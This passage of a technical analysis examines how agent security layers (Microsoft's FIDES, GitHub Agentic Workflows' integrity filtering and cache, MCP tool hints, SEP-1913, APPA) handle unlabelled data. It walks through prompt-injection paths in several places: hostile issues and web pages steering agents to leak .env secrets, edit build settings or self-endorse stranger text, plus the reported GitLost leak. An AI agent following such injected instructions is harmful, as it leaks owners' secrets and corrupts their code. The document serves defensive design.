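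`post_comment` has no integrity requirement, so an attacker could still use a hostile issue to make the agent post a public comment of their choosing, such as a link to malware. Microsoft wrote in the announcement that FIDES blocks the agent from posting comments while any untrusted content is in scope, but the code printed there doesn't enforce that rule. If it did, the agent couldn't reply to any issue it had read.

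Sinks can lack a declaration too. `read_file` has no requirements, and in Microsoft's walkthrough it runs in an untrusted context. This suggests that a tool without requirements can always run, in which case a newly added email tool would fail open until someone restricted it. However, the configuration also has a list, `allow_untrusted_tools`, which Microsoft's documentation describes as the tools that may run when the context is untrusted. `read_file` isn't on the example's list, so if only listed tools could run, the agent couldn't have opened `.env`. The documentation doesn't explain how the list interacts with the tools' own requirements.

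### A second model that reads without tools

In the simplified run above, the main model reads the issue directly. By default, however, FIDES hides untrusted text from the main model. The middleware stores the text and puts a reference such as `var_abc123` in the context instead.

To find out what the issue is about, the agent sends the reference and a question to a quarantined model, which has no tools and receives only the question and the stored text. If the issue contains an instruction to open `.env`, the model can at most repeat those words in its answer. FIDES labels the answer untrusted, as SPA does. The agent can also inspect the stored text directly, but Microsoft's researchers note that this taints the context.

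In the research design, Costa and colleagues hid data only when it would change the context's label and so restrict later tool calls. This let an agent with a trusted context learn something from an untrusted document and still use its more sensitive tools. They also used constrained decoding, which forces a model's output into a fixed format, to extract only the type of information the agent needed. Their labels recorded this type, so a policy could treat a yes-or-no answer, which can't contain a command, differently from free text.

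Using a quarantined model means paying for a second model call, and the agent has to work from summaries. Microsoft suggests using a cheaper model here. If the developer doesn't supply a quarantined model, FIDES returns placeholder answers, and the agent gets no information from the hidden text.

FIDES hides content based on its integrity label. If an unlabelled web page counts as trusted, the main model reads it directly and it doesn't trigger the check on `write_file`, so it gets past both defences. If unlabelled data counts as untrusted, even a harmless page from the company's own handbook goes into storage, and the agent has to query the second model about it.

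### Four rules for the same missing label

Microsoft wrote in the announcement's list of limitations that a tool the developer forgot to label is "treated as trusted/public". It asked developers whether they would prefer a stricter default that treats any unlabelled tool as untrusted.

The later documentation gives the stricter default, but two of its other rules can apply to the same data. Suppose a developer adds a tool called `fetch_page` and forgets to label it. In a new session, the user gives the agent the address of a web page and asks it to update the README from that page. The request and the address are trusted and public. A stranger has edited the page to include an instruction to change the project's build settings. The agent fetches the page and then calls `write_file`.

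| Published rule | Where | Label of the page | Does `write_file` run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forgotten tool is trusted and public | announcement | trusted, public | **yes** |
| A content item without a label is trusted and public | documentation | trusted, public | **yes** |
| Unlabelled tool output is untrusted and public | documentation | untrusted, public | no |
| A tool with no declaration inherits the labels of its inputs | documentation | trusted, public | **yes** |

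Three of the rules let the stranger's instruction reach `write_file`. The remaining rule blocks the call.

The announcement and the documentation may describe different versions of the code, although the documentation doesn't mention a change of default. A version difference wouldn't explain why the documentation also contradicts itself. It says that FIDES labels a tool's result with the individual item's label if there is one, otherwise with the tool's `source_integrity` setting, and otherwise with the combined labels of the tool's inputs. But it also says that the configurable default, `default_integrity`, applies when a result has no explicit label and its tool has no `source_integrity`, which is when the result is supposed to inherit its inputs' labels.

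The two rules would be compatible if FIDES first checked the inputs for labels and used the default only when it found none. The label on the result of `fetch_page` would then depend on whether the address had a label when it reached the tool. Microsoft doesn't state this order in either document, so readers can't tell from them which label the page receives.

The rule for individual content items makes more sense when applied to the developer's own text. The operator's instructions are content too, and there is little reason to distrust them just because nobody labelled them. Microsoft calls this the safe default for "developer-controlled data". But a content item from a tool the developer forgot to label looks the same. The problem could also affect a partly labelled tool. If a developer extends `read_issue` to return comments as separate items and labels only the issue, the comments are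 both unlabelled tool output and unlabelled content items.

Inheritance suits tools that only transform their inputs. A summary of an untrusted document should be untrusted, and the rule gets this right without any work from the developer. It fails for `fetch_page` because the address is not the only input. If $u$ is the address and $w$ is whatever the web server returns, the correct integrity label is

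$$\min(\lambda(u), \lambda(w)),$$

but a tracker that looks only at the arguments calculates $\lambda(u)$. FlowDroid's rule for native functions has the same weakness, since it can't account for private data that a function reads for itself.

The mistake is harder to notice in the triage agent because an address from an issue would normally be untrusted, and the page would inherit the correct label from it. A test that starts with an issue would therefore pass, but the page would get the wrong label if a user supplied the address.

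In its general safety advice, Microsoft tells developers to treat arguments chosen by the model as untrusted input, like text a visitor types into a website. If FIDES labelled every such argument untrusted, the fetched page would inherit that label. But so would the output of every other undeclared tool, including one that only converts dates.

Developers can avoid the conflict by setting `source_integrity` to untrusted on every tool that brings in outside text. According to the documentation, this setting overrides inheritance. It also removes the need for the default. The setting covers only integrity, so a tool that returns private data also needs a confidentiality label on each item.

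### Untrusted but public

Microsoft describes "untrusted and public" as a default that fails closed. This is correct for integrity, but the default fails open for confidentiality, as the default in the Android tools does.

The triage agent can also leak secrets if the missing label is on `read_file` instead of `fetch_page`. The agent reads the hostile issue and opens `.env`, which nobody has marked as private. The announcement's rule treats the secrets as trusted and public, and the stricter default treats them as untrusted and public. If they inherit the labels of the call that requested them, they are still public, because the issue was. `post_comment` accepts public data, so every published rule allows the agent to post the secrets. FIDES detects no violation, so the user gets no approval request.

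The next table compares four possible defaults. In each test, the agent starts a new session and calls one unlabelled tool. The tool returns a hostile web page in the first test, a customer's private record in the second, and a harmless public page in the third.

| Default | Hostile page leads to `write_file` | Private record goes into a public comment | Public page goes into a public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
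| trusted, public | **runs** | **runs** | runs |
| untrusted, public | blocked | **runs** | runs |
| trusted, private | **runs** | blocked | **blocked** |
| untrusted, private | blocked | blocked | **blocked** |

The entries in bold are wrong. No default is right for all three, for the same reason as in the example of the office agent with the calendar and link previews.

Microsoft doesn't say why it chose public, but the last column suggests a reason. With a private default, an agent that called one unlabelled tool couldn't post publicly for the rest of the run, even if the tool had only returned the weather. This would seriously restrict a triage agent whose job is to write comments. A private default might be better for an agent that handles medical records and rarely posts anything.

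Developers can change both the integrity and confidentiality defaults. The strictest setting is untrusted and `user_identity`. Private is a weaker confidentiality default because a password labelled private could still leak through a sink that accepts private data. Microsoft advises changing the integrity default to trusted only for a closed set of tools that someone has fully checked. It gives no similar warning about leaving confidentiality at public.

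### Labels that must last from one run to the next

FIDES calculates the context's label from everything the model has read during a run, but a conversation can contain several runs. Suppose the user asks the triage agent to summarise the hostile issue, then in a later run asks it to correct a spelling mistake in the README. The model receives the earlier messages again, including the issue's text. If the tracker began the new run with a fresh label, the context would count as trusted, and `write_file` would accept a call that the issue had influenced.

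This is a second-order flow like the PIN attack, but it goes through the chat history instead of the database. The same two repairs are available.

Microsoft was still fixing this part of FIDES six months after its release. According to Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 1.26.0, from 13 November 2026, classifies replayed messages that lack a stamp "conservatively", which presumably means as untrusted.

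Some conversations are harder to check because a model provider stores the history on its own servers. The new version ties FIDES's state to the exact history the conversation will continue from. If that history is opaque, altered or partly archived, FIDES stops before it sends anything to the model. This is stricter than applying an untrusted label, which would still have let the agent use its less sensitive tools.

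The same version lets developers supply a function, `message_labeler`, to classify messages from context providers, which add material such as memories, user profiles or search results to the model's context. This text doesn't come from a tool call, so a strict default for tool output may not cover it. The function is optional, and the application's developers have to decide how to label each message.

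Other releases in October and November closed different gaps:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20.0 | 2 October | FIDES labels newly discovered tools from outside servers before the agent can call them |
| 1.21.0 | 8 October | The library warns developers when tools that run model-written code can't support FIDES |
| 1.24.0 | 30 October | Each FIDES configuration keeps its own quarantined model |
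| 1.25.0 | 7 November | FIDES refuses to proceed if a tool's policy is invalid, and retrieves hidden text for a call only after the policy check |

The change in version 1.20.0 concerns timing. If an agent can call a tool before the tracker has the tool's label, the tracker may apply the default label to the result even though the tool has its own. Windows had a similar problem when a program checked a download's zone before the browser had written the mark.

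Version 1.21.0 warns about using FIDES with CodeAct, a method in which the model writes a program that calls several tools instead of requesting each call separately. FIDES works between tool calls, so it needs access to those calls and the data that passes between them. The warning doesn't add the missing protection, so a developer who ignores it may have an agent with FIDES switched on but part of its activity unchecked. The fail-closed choice would be to refuse to run the two features together.

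The policy fix in version 1.25.0 applies the principle of fail-safe defaults to the checker itself. If a developer mistypes the highest confidentiality level that a tool accepts, FIDES can't determine the intended level, and permitting the call could leak confidential data.

### Dry-run mode

Microsoft recommends that developers adding FIDES to an existing agent start with a dry run. When they set `enable_policy_enforcement` to false, FIDES still propagates labels but blocks no calls, and the audit log shows which calls it would have blocked. The developers turn enforcement on once the rate of false alarms is acceptable.

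The documents leave open what FIDES does with an unlabelled tool, but a dry run can show how the installed version behaves. In a new session, a developer leaves the defaults unchanged, turns off the hiding of untrusted text, and has the agent fetch a page from a trusted address with an unlabelled tool. The agent then calls `write_file`. If the log contains a violation, FIDES treated the page as untrusted. If it doesn't, the page inherited the address's label or counted as trusted for some other reason.

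If the untrusted default does apply, the log will help the developer find harmless tools that lack labels. For instance, if an agent reads the company's style guide through an unlabelled tool and then edits a file, the log will show that FIDES would have blocked the edit. The developer can trace the untrusted label to the style guide and mark that source as trusted, much as WASP's learning mode helped to complete its trusted list.

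The log of blocked calls is less useful for finding gaps that fail open, because it doesn't record calls that satisfy the policy. If an unlabelled customer database counts as public, the agent can put customer records in a public comment without the call appearing in the log.

A developer can find these gaps by comparing two dry runs of the same tests, provided that the configured defaults apply to unlabelled tools. The default is trusted and public in one run, and untrusted and `user_identity` in the other. Raising a restriction can't make a forbidden call acceptable, so the stricter run will report every violation from the looser one. Any additional violation is a call whose outcome depends on a missing label. In the customer example, `post_comment` would appear only in the stricter log, and the developer could trace the data back to the unlabelled database.

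The comparison works only if both runs make the same tool calls, and a language model may make different ones the second time. Replaying a recorded sequence of calls avoids this. The tests will reveal an unlabelled tool only if they call it and then call a sink that would refuse its data. The developer should use a test repository with invented secrets, because a successful attack during a dry run still posts the comment.

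## GitHub Agentic Workflows: filtering by author, with a second route and a cache to cover

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs AI agents inside a repository, for example to sort new issues, review code or update documentation. FIDES lets an agent read a stranger's text and then restricts what the agent may do, whereas GitHub's system removes the text before the model can read it. The system gives each issue, comment and commit a level of trust based on who posted it and whether a maintainer has accepted it. GitHub calls this integrity filtering.

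The filter selects content by its author and ignores the wording. In *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, argues that filters for suspicious wording have to keep up with attackers, who rephrase their instructions or split them across several fields.

### Levels and thresholds

The agent reaches GitHub's data through a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and the servers that provide its tools. When the GitHub server returns a list of issues or comments, a component called a guard gives every item one of five levels:

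| Level | Items |
|---|---|
| `merged` | merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | items from owners, members, collaborators and trusted bots; pull requests from branches inside a public repository; everything in private repositories |
| `unapproved` | items from past and first-time contributors |
| `none` | items from everyone else |
| `blocked` | items from users on a block list |

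The workflow's developer sets a threshold, `min-integrity`, and the gateway removes every item below it. The GitHub-specific logic is in the guard rather than in the code that compares levels, so GitHub can reuse that code for other sources.

In this invented example, four people comment on an issue about a failed build in a public repository:

| Comment | Level | Visible at `merged` | at `approved` | at `unapproved` | at `none` |
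|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, a member, asks for the build log | `approved` | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben, a past contributor, posts the log | `unapproved` | no | no | yes | yes |
| Chloe, a newcomer, posts a correct fix | `none` | no | no | no | yes |
| Dan, on the block list, tells the agent to delete the tests | `blocked` | no | no | no | no |

If nobody had blocked Dan, that comment would have the same level as Chloe's, and no threshold could separate the two. At `merged`, the agent can't read even Ana's comment, because nobody can merge a comment. GitHub Next recommends this threshold for agents that review or restructure code. The threshold relies on careful review, because once a maintainer merges a stranger's patch, the patch and any instructions in its code comments rise to the highest level.

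The agent receives a shorter list and isn't told that anything is missing. At `approved`, it might ask Ben for a log that he has already posted. But nothing from GitHub can lower the trust of the context below the threshold, so the agent keeps all its tools throughout the run. The documentation for the gateway's *config* (2026) package also lists a "propagate" mode, which lets the agent read the item and lowers the agent's label, as the Copilot CLI tracker does.

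### How maintainers endorse a stranger's text

Maintainers can raise or lower the level of particular items. One way is through GitHub's own labels, the tags that people attach to issues and pull requests. If $b(x)$ is the level that an item $x$ gets from its author and merge status, GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification*, a draft, requires the gateway to apply the first of these rules that fits:

$$\lambda(x)=\begin{cases}\text{blocked} & \text{if the author is on the block list}\\ \text{none} & \text{if } x \text{ has a refusal label}\\ \max(b(x),\text{approved}) & \text{if the author is on the trusted list or } x \text{ has an approval label}\\ b(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

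A refusal label therefore overrides an approval label, but a workflow with the threshold `none` can still read the refused item.

The trusted list covers everything an account posts, which suits a contractor whom GitHub counts as an ordinary contributor. An approval label covers one issue or pull request. Developers can also turn on endorsement by reaction. A thumbs-up or heart from a maintainer then raises a single comment to `approved`, and a thumbs-down lowers it to `none`. If Ana gave Chloe's comment a thumbs-up, the agent could read the fix without reading everything else from newcomers.

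For reactions, the gateway checks that the person who reacted has a high enough level. The published rule for approval labels requires only that the label be present, and an agent may have permission to add labels. GitHub Next's sample configuration treats `triaged` as an approval label. If a sorting agent reads strangers' issues and marks them `triaged`, it endorses them for every workflow with that setting, even though no person has decided to trust them. An attacker would only have to persuade the sorting agent to add the label.

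Authors can also edit an issue after a maintainer has endorsed it. Nothing in the published rules withdraws the endorsement when the text changes, so maintainers would have to watch for edits themselves.

GitHub Next acknowledges that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can post at the `approved` level. Trusted bots can cause a similar problem without a break-in. Dependabot, which proposes updates to the packages a project uses, copies their release notes into its pull requests. The notes get the bot's level, although an outsider wrote them.

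### Public and private repositories

In a public repository, GitHub sets the threshold to `approved` if the workflow doesn't specify one. In private and internal repositories, GitHub applies no policy by default, so the agent can read content from every user. Even if a developer sets a threshold in a private repository, every item there counts as `approved`.

Both rules for private repositories treat anyone who can post there as trustworthy, because the owner has admitted them. But an employee may paste in a customer's email, or a support system may open an issue for each complaint. The text then gets a trusted label even though a stranger wrote it. A stricter default for missing labels wouldn't help, because the label is wrong rather than missing.

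The assumption also fails when an agent in a private repository reads from a public one. The repository scope defaults to every repository the workflow's access token can reach.

| What the agent reads from a private repository's workflow | No policy (the default) | Threshold set to `approved` |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's issue in the private repository | passes | passes |
| A customer's email, copied into the private repository | passes | passes |
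| A stranger's issue in the company's public repository | **passes** | removed |

A threshold of `approved` would hide none of the private repository's own text unless someone had blocked the text's author or attached a refusal label. Otherwise it would affect only text from elsewhere, so the open default is hard to justify as a convenience. In July 2026, GitHub's coding agent, Copilot (2026), wrote a change to the guard-policy specification that includes a requirement that a missing policy not be permissive. The default for private repositories appears to conflict with this.

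The public default clearly hampers agents whose job is to read what strangers post. The gateway logs each removed item with its author, the tool that fetched it and the reason for removal. GitHub's *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026) for 1 April counts 439 removals over two days, 315 of them from two workflows that sort issues. The agents in these workflows were failing at their main task because they kept trying to process issues they couldn't read. The same issues appeared in run after run, so the number of distinct issues was smaller than 439.

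GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance lowers the threshold to `unapproved` so that the agent can read contributors' issues. This still hides issues written by people who have never contributed, who may report most of the bugs. A threshold of `none` would let the agent read every issue, including any that contain attacks. A maintainer could instead endorse harmless issues one at a time, but would have to read every issue to do so, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

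### Text that arrives before the agent starts

A workflow can run ordinary commands before it starts the agent. One of them might use `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, to download all open issues into a file for the agent to read. The gateway checks the agent's tool calls to the GitHub server, so it would miss both the download and the agent's reading of the file.

GitHub closed this route with a proxy that intercepts `gh` requests during setup and filters the responses. According to the gateway's documentation, GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), the proxy maps about 25 URL patterns and queries to GitHub's GraphQL interface to the tools that the guard can label. Developers have to update those patterns as GitHub's interfaces change.

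The proxy applies the threshold and the repository scope but none of the lists of users and labels, because the workflow works out their values only after the proxy has started. With a threshold of `approved`, the two filters disagree on these items:

| Issue in a public repository | Proxy, before the agent starts | Gateway, while the agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| From a member on the block list | **passes** | removed |
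| From a member, with a refusal label | **passes** | removed |
| From a contractor on the trusted list | removed | passes |
| From a stranger, with an approval label | removed | passes |

The first row matters most. GitHub's example block list includes an entry called `compromised-account`. If that account belongs to a member, its posts start at `approved`, and only the block list would stop them. A setup step would still download the attacker's text.

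Developers can switch the proxy off with `integrity-proxy: false` if a setup step needs unfiltered data. GitHub states that the policy still applies to the agent, but it protects only the agent's tool calls. If the setup step saves a stranger's comment in a file and the agent opens the file, the comment reaches the model unfiltered.

The proxy may also be missing when nobody has switched it off. The compiler, which turns the developer's description into a runnable workflow, adds the proxy when `min-integrity` is set, but the automatic threshold for public repositories takes effect only when the workflow runs. Read literally, the documentation means a public workflow relying on the default gets the gateway's filter but no proxy. Setting `min-integrity: approved` explicitly avoids this uncertainty.

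Text also enters through the event that starts a workflow, such as a new issue or comment. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a step that sanitizes this text by disabling user mentions, converting HTML tags, removing links to domains outside an allowed list and shortening very long text. An instruction in plain English would survive this step. GitHub also checks the role of the person who triggers the workflow, but that person may not have written the text. For example, a maintainer who assigns a stranger's issue to a colleague can start a run that begins with the stranger's text.

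### A server without a guard

The GitHub guard can label only GitHub's data. GitHub Next says that each new source, such as the project tracker Jira, needs its own guard. Until someone writes one, the result depends on how the gateway classifies calls to that source's server.

The gateway represents levels as sets of tags, with each level including the tags of the levels below it. Let $I_a$ be the set that the agent's threshold requires and $I_r$ the set on the data or server it wants to use. The gateway allows a read if $I_r \supseteq I_a$ and a write if $I_r \subseteq I_a$. With a threshold of `approved`,

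$$I_a = \{\text{none}, \text{unapproved}, \text{approved}\}.$$

Ben's comment has the tags $\{\text{none}, \text{unapproved}\}$. It lacks `approved`, so the agent can't read it.

A server with no guard of its own gets a "noop" guard, which attaches no tags, so $I_r = \varnothing$. The empty set doesn't contain $I_a$, so the gateway blocks the read. A missing label therefore ranks below even `none`, and reads fail closed. But the empty set is a subset of every set, so a write to the same server passes the integrity check.

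The refusal caused trouble for servers that only handle the agent's output, such as the one that collects proposed comments and pull requests. GitHub solved this with the "write-sink" policy, which classifies every call to such a server as a write. The policy is reasonable for a server that returns little more than a confirmation.

In March 2026, GitHub's developers prepared a change that applies the same policy to every non-GitHub server, including a web browser, a web-page fetcher and any custom tools. Its stated purpose was to filter only input from GitHub. Fetching a page is both a write and a read, because the agent sends out an address and gets a stranger's text back. If the gateway treats the whole call as a write, it doesn't check the page's integrity. The change therefore replaces a default that blocked useful tools with one that lets unlabelled text through.

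Of the four comments, the GitHub server returns only Ana's at `approved`. But if the workflow's firewall allows the connection, the agent can open the issue's public web page in the browser and read whatever the page displays, including Dan's instruction.

The firewall provides some protection by blocking domains that aren't on a list, but an allowed domain can still contain text written by strangers. For example, GitHub's ready-made lists for Python and JavaScript projects include PyPI and npm, where anyone can publish a package with any description they like.

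GitHub's *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026) for 19 March attributes all of the roughly 1,500 removals to the GitHub server and none to the browser or custom tools. Like the FIDES dry-run log, it can't reveal gaps that fail open, so the lack of entries for the browser and custom tools doesn't show that they returned nothing suspicious.

If hostile text gets through, other parts of the system limit the damage. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists staging and vetting all writes among its design principles. The agent has read-only access to the repository and can only propose a comment or a code change. A separate job then inspects the proposals, partly with another AI model, before a third job carries them out.

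Integrity filtering doesn't prevent leaks of private data. GitHub Next wrote that the system tracked which private repositories data came from but didn't yet stop that data from going elsewhere. In July, InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reported an exploit called GitLost, in which instructions in a public issue got a workflow to post private data in a public comment. *feat* (2026), a code change that Copilot wrote and GitHub merged on 12 July, shows that the gateway's specification had by then gained default restrictions on private-to-public flows. The change lets developers turn off these restrictions completely or for chosen servers.

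### Files that return from the cache

An agent can save notes in a directory called cache memory and read them in its next run. GitHub's *Cache Memory* gives a retention period of seven days. The original design stored these files without a level. An agent that had read a hostile issue could therefore save the issue's instructions, and a later agent with a higher threshold could read them as its own notes.

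GitHub's specification for safe outputs, the system that handles the agent's proposed changes, now requires a separate Git branch for each level. A setup step selects the branch that matches the run's threshold and merges in the branches above it. After the run, another step saves the agent's changes to the selected branch. The agent sees ordinary files throughout.

| Run's threshold | Levels whose files it can read |
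|---|---|
| `merged` | `merged` |
| `approved` | `merged`, `approved` |
| `unapproved` | `merged`, `approved`, `unapproved` |
| `none`, or no policy | all four |

A sorting agent at `none` can thus read notes from a code-review agent at `approved`, but the code-review agent can't read the sorting agent's notes. The files get the run's threshold as their level, which is safe if everything the agent read met that threshold. If an agent at `approved` also fetched a hostile web page through a server without a guard, its notes on the page still go into the `approved` branch, so content that had no label now has a false one.

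Runs without a policy save their files at `none`. This is cautious for writing, but such runs can also read files from every level. A public workflow that relies on the automatic threshold has no configured policy, so the specification puts its runs in this group too. Its agent can't read strangers' comments directly, but it may be able to read another agent's notes about those comments.

The name of each saved cache includes the level and a short code calculated from the policy. At the start of a run, the workflow looks for the latest cache whose name begins with the first of these prefixes, and tries the next one if it finds nothing:

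```
memory-approved-7e4d9f12-review-
memory-approved-7e4d9f12-
memory-
```

The code in the middle is meant to make old files unusable when the policy changes, but the last prefix matches every cache, whatever its level or policy. The separate branches still hide lower-level files from the agent, but they don't separate files saved at the same level under different policies. Suppose a maintainer adds a compromised account to the block list. The code changes, so the first two prefixes match nothing, but the third can restore a cache whose `approved` branch contains notes on that account's posts.

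The code covers the threshold, the repository scope and the block list, but not approval labels, refusal labels or, so far, the trusted list. Changes to these last three don't alter the code, so if a maintainer removes a contractor from the trusted list, notes based on the contractor's earlier posts remain available.

The agent can also access the labels, because the Git data that records the branches is in the same directory as the agent's notes. The chapter's twelve requirements don't include protecting that data from the agent, although an implementation may protect it.

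Files from before the change have no level, and the specification requires the setup step to import them into `merged`, the most trusted branch, where every later run can read them. The specification also states that these files have no record of where they came from and that using them blindly would give no security guarantee. It says the new workflow won't find the old caches because their names differ, but the `memory-` prefix matches the old names, and the specification states that GitHub kept the prefix for this migration.

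An old cache would normally expire within days, but once the setup step has imported it, each run saves the files again under their new level. A hostile note from an unfiltered run could therefore remain in the `merged` branch for as long as the workflow keeps running. Importing old files at `none` would have kept them available to agents with the lowest threshold and hidden them from the rest. Maintainers can avoid the problem by deleting old caches before they upgrade, though they would also lose any useful notes the agent had saved.

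## Agent connectors without annotations: cautious defaults in the Model Context Protocol

GitHub's gateway reaches the tool servers behind it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard. A supplier writes a server that offers one or more tools, and any application that supports MCP can connect to it through a component called a client. Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, cites a directory that listed more than 16,000 servers in July 2025.

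People who connect an agent to a server usually haven't written the server's tools, so the client depends on the supplier to describe what the tools do.

### Four hints and their defaults

Since March 2025, suppliers have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. All four are optional, and the specification gives a default for each. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol explained them in a blog post in March 2026:

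| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a client can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool changes nothing | false | skip the confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | true | warn the user if true |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call has no further effect | false | retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | the tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | true | check the output for untrusted text if true |

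For integrity, the specification fails closed, so a tool's output is treated as untrusted when its hints are missing. If a supplier publishes a calculator without hints, a client that follows the specification assumes it might delete data and return text from an untrusted source. These defaults are too strict for the calculator but right about the output of an unannotated tool that fetches web pages.

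The Model Context Protocol has no confidentiality hint to indicate whether a tool returns private data. Its `openWorldHint` covers both tools that read strangers' text and tools that send data to strangers, which are separate risks. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on proposed annotations, describes a separate `egressHint` for tools that can send data out of the system.

A hint can also describe a tool accurately but mislead clients about the tool's data. The page *v2026_07_28* of the Model Context Protocol's Python library gives a memory tool as its example of a closed world. But if an agent has saved text from a hostile website in its memory, the tool returns that text, and a client that trusts the output of every closed-world tool would trust the website's text too.

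### How the cautious default gets lost

The protocol's maintainers reported in March 2026 that many servers omit the hints and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. The client's code therefore determines what happens to data from an unannotated tool, whatever the specification recommends. If the client assumes that a tool without hints is harmless, the system fails open.

This can happen through an ordinary programming shortcut. In the Python library's internal classes for the July 2026 version of MCP, the defaults appear only in comments. When a server omits a hint, its value is `None`, which Python treats as false in a condition. Suppose a client developer uses those values directly:

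```python
if hints.read_only_hint:
    skip_confirmation()

if hints.open_world_hint:
    mark_result_untrusted()
```

For a tool without hints, neither condition holds. The client correctly asks for confirmation but fails to mark the result as untrusted. Treating a missing hint as false works for the two hints that default to false, but not for the two that default to true. Writing `if hints.open_world_hint is not False` would fix the second condition.

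According to the maintainers, most clients also trust any server the user has installed, whether it is a company's own or comes from an unknown supplier. The NSA warns that a server which users already trust can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without a new approval. It describes a demonstration in which a malicious server presented a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use. The hostile instruction got the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages.

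### Hints from servers that may lie

A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. During the maintainers' review of the original proposal, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers said the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with it otherwise. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title.

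As a compromise, the maintainers called every annotation a hint, told clients to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server, and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

There are good arguments for keeping hints. A company that runs its own servers knows who wrote the annotations and can base rules on them. A client that has other evidence can also consider a hint of uncertain quality when making a decision. The maintainers add that a display title is useful from any server, since at worst the screen shows a bad name.

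For security decisions, though, Hosmer's position follows from the defaults. Each default is already the more cautious of the two values, so a hint can change a strict client's behaviour only by relaxing it. The client already assumes `destructiveHint: true`, and a dishonest supplier would write `destructiveHint: false`. A strict client that ignores hints from untrusted servers therefore loses convenience but no protection. A client that fails open can benefit from `destructiveHint: true` even from an unknown supplier, because an attacker has little reason to add a false warning.

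The maintainers advise using hints from untrusted servers to inform the user, and relying on network restrictions or sandboxes for guarantees.

### Labels on results: SEP-1913

A hint describes a tool in general, but a tool that reads files from GitHub may return public code in one call and private code in the next. Specification Enhancement Proposal 1913 (SEP-1913), by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would let servers label each result with its trustworthiness and sensitivity. It responds to problems the two companies had when running MCP in production.

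The client would combine these labels over a session. Sensitivity could rise but never fall, a yes-or-no warning would stay on once any result had set it, and the record of where data came from would accumulate. If $s$ is the session's sensitivity, $h$ one of its warnings and $A$ its set of origins, a result labelled $(s', h', A')$ changes them to

$$(\max(s, s'),\; h \lor h',\; A \cup A').$$

As in other taint trackers, an unlabeled result does not change the session's taint unless the client supplies a default. A dishonest server can benefit from omitting a warning from its own results, but not from adding one.

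MCP has not adopted the proposal, SEP-1913. MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a group in April 2026 to study annotations, lists SEP-1913 as a draft and whether to annotate results at all as an open question. The group can only make recommendations. MCP's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to tool annotations in the July revision, and the MCP index of accepted and final proposals, whose newest entry dates from October, doesn't include SEP-1913.

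The July revision added a required field, `cacheScope`, with the values "public" and "private". It only determines whether a shared cache may store a response, although it resembles a confidentiality label. Servers have to include it when they list their tools or return a stored resource, but not when they return the result of a tool call.

### Gradual annotation in APPA

Until suppliers label their results, anyone who enforces a policy over MCP tools has to work with incomplete annotations. The policy system APPA is designed for this situation. It postpones deciding which outputs get the label until the data reaches a sink, whereas an Android analysis tool has to decide as soon as it meets a library call for which it has no model.

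It does this with a partial label $(L, U)$. $L$ combines all the labels that APPA knows, and $U$ is the set of sources whose labels are missing. When two pieces of data meet, their partial labels combine as

$$(L \wedge L',\; U \cup U').$$

At the sink, a cast (a registered rule) can supply the missing label $\lambda$. APPA accepts $\lambda$ only if it is no more permissive than a ceiling the developer set in advance. The known label $L$ then becomes $L \wedge \lambda$, so a cast can tighten $L$ but never loosen it.

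The following example adapts labels from a proof by Kravchenko and colleagues. A legal assistant's context is trusted, and both the company's staff and its outside lawyer may see it:

$$L = (\{\text{staff}, \text{lawyer}\}, \text{trusted}), \qquad U = \varnothing.$$

The agent uses an unannotated tool to read a ledger that only staff may see. $L$ doesn't change, and $U$ becomes $\{\text{ledger}\}$. The agent then tries to email a summary to the lawyer. The email tool requires every recipient to be a permitted reader. The lawyer is one of the readers in $L$, but APPA can't approve the email yet because $U$ isn't empty.

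Suppose a cast correctly returns $(\{\text{staff}\}, \text{trusted})$ for the ledger. The readers become

$$\{\text{staff}, \text{lawyer}\} \cap \{\text{staff}\} = \{\text{staff}\},$$

and APPA blocks the email. The next table shows what happens with other casts, and what happens if the agent emails a colleague instead. Bold entries are wrong.

| Readers the cast returns | Ceiling on readers | Email to the lawyer | Email to a colleague |
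|---|---|---|---|
| no cast | none | blocked | **blocked** |
| staff | staff | blocked | sent |
| staff and lawyer | staff | blocked: above the ceiling | **blocked** |
| staff and lawyer | staff and lawyer | **sent** | sent |

Without a cast, APPA behaves like any fail-closed tracker and blocks the harmless email too. A correct cast lets that email through. A low ceiling limits the damage from a mistaken cast, but someone has to know enough about the ledger to set the ceiling. Kravchenko and colleagues proved that if every cast is at least as strict as a complete annotation would be, any check that passes with partial labels would also pass with complete ones.

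This protection covers data from unannotated tools, not what those tools do with data. An email tool without annotations has no stated requirements, so APPA's rules give it no check that data with a missing label could fail. Tools that read and send in one call are also a problem. Kravchenko and colleagues describe one that reads a confidential ledger and emails it. A tracker that checks the context's current label would allow the call and detect the confidential data only after the email was sent. APPA calculates the label the call would produce before running it, but only if the tool declares what it reads. A team that adopts APPA gradually should therefore first annotate its sinks and any tools that both read and send.

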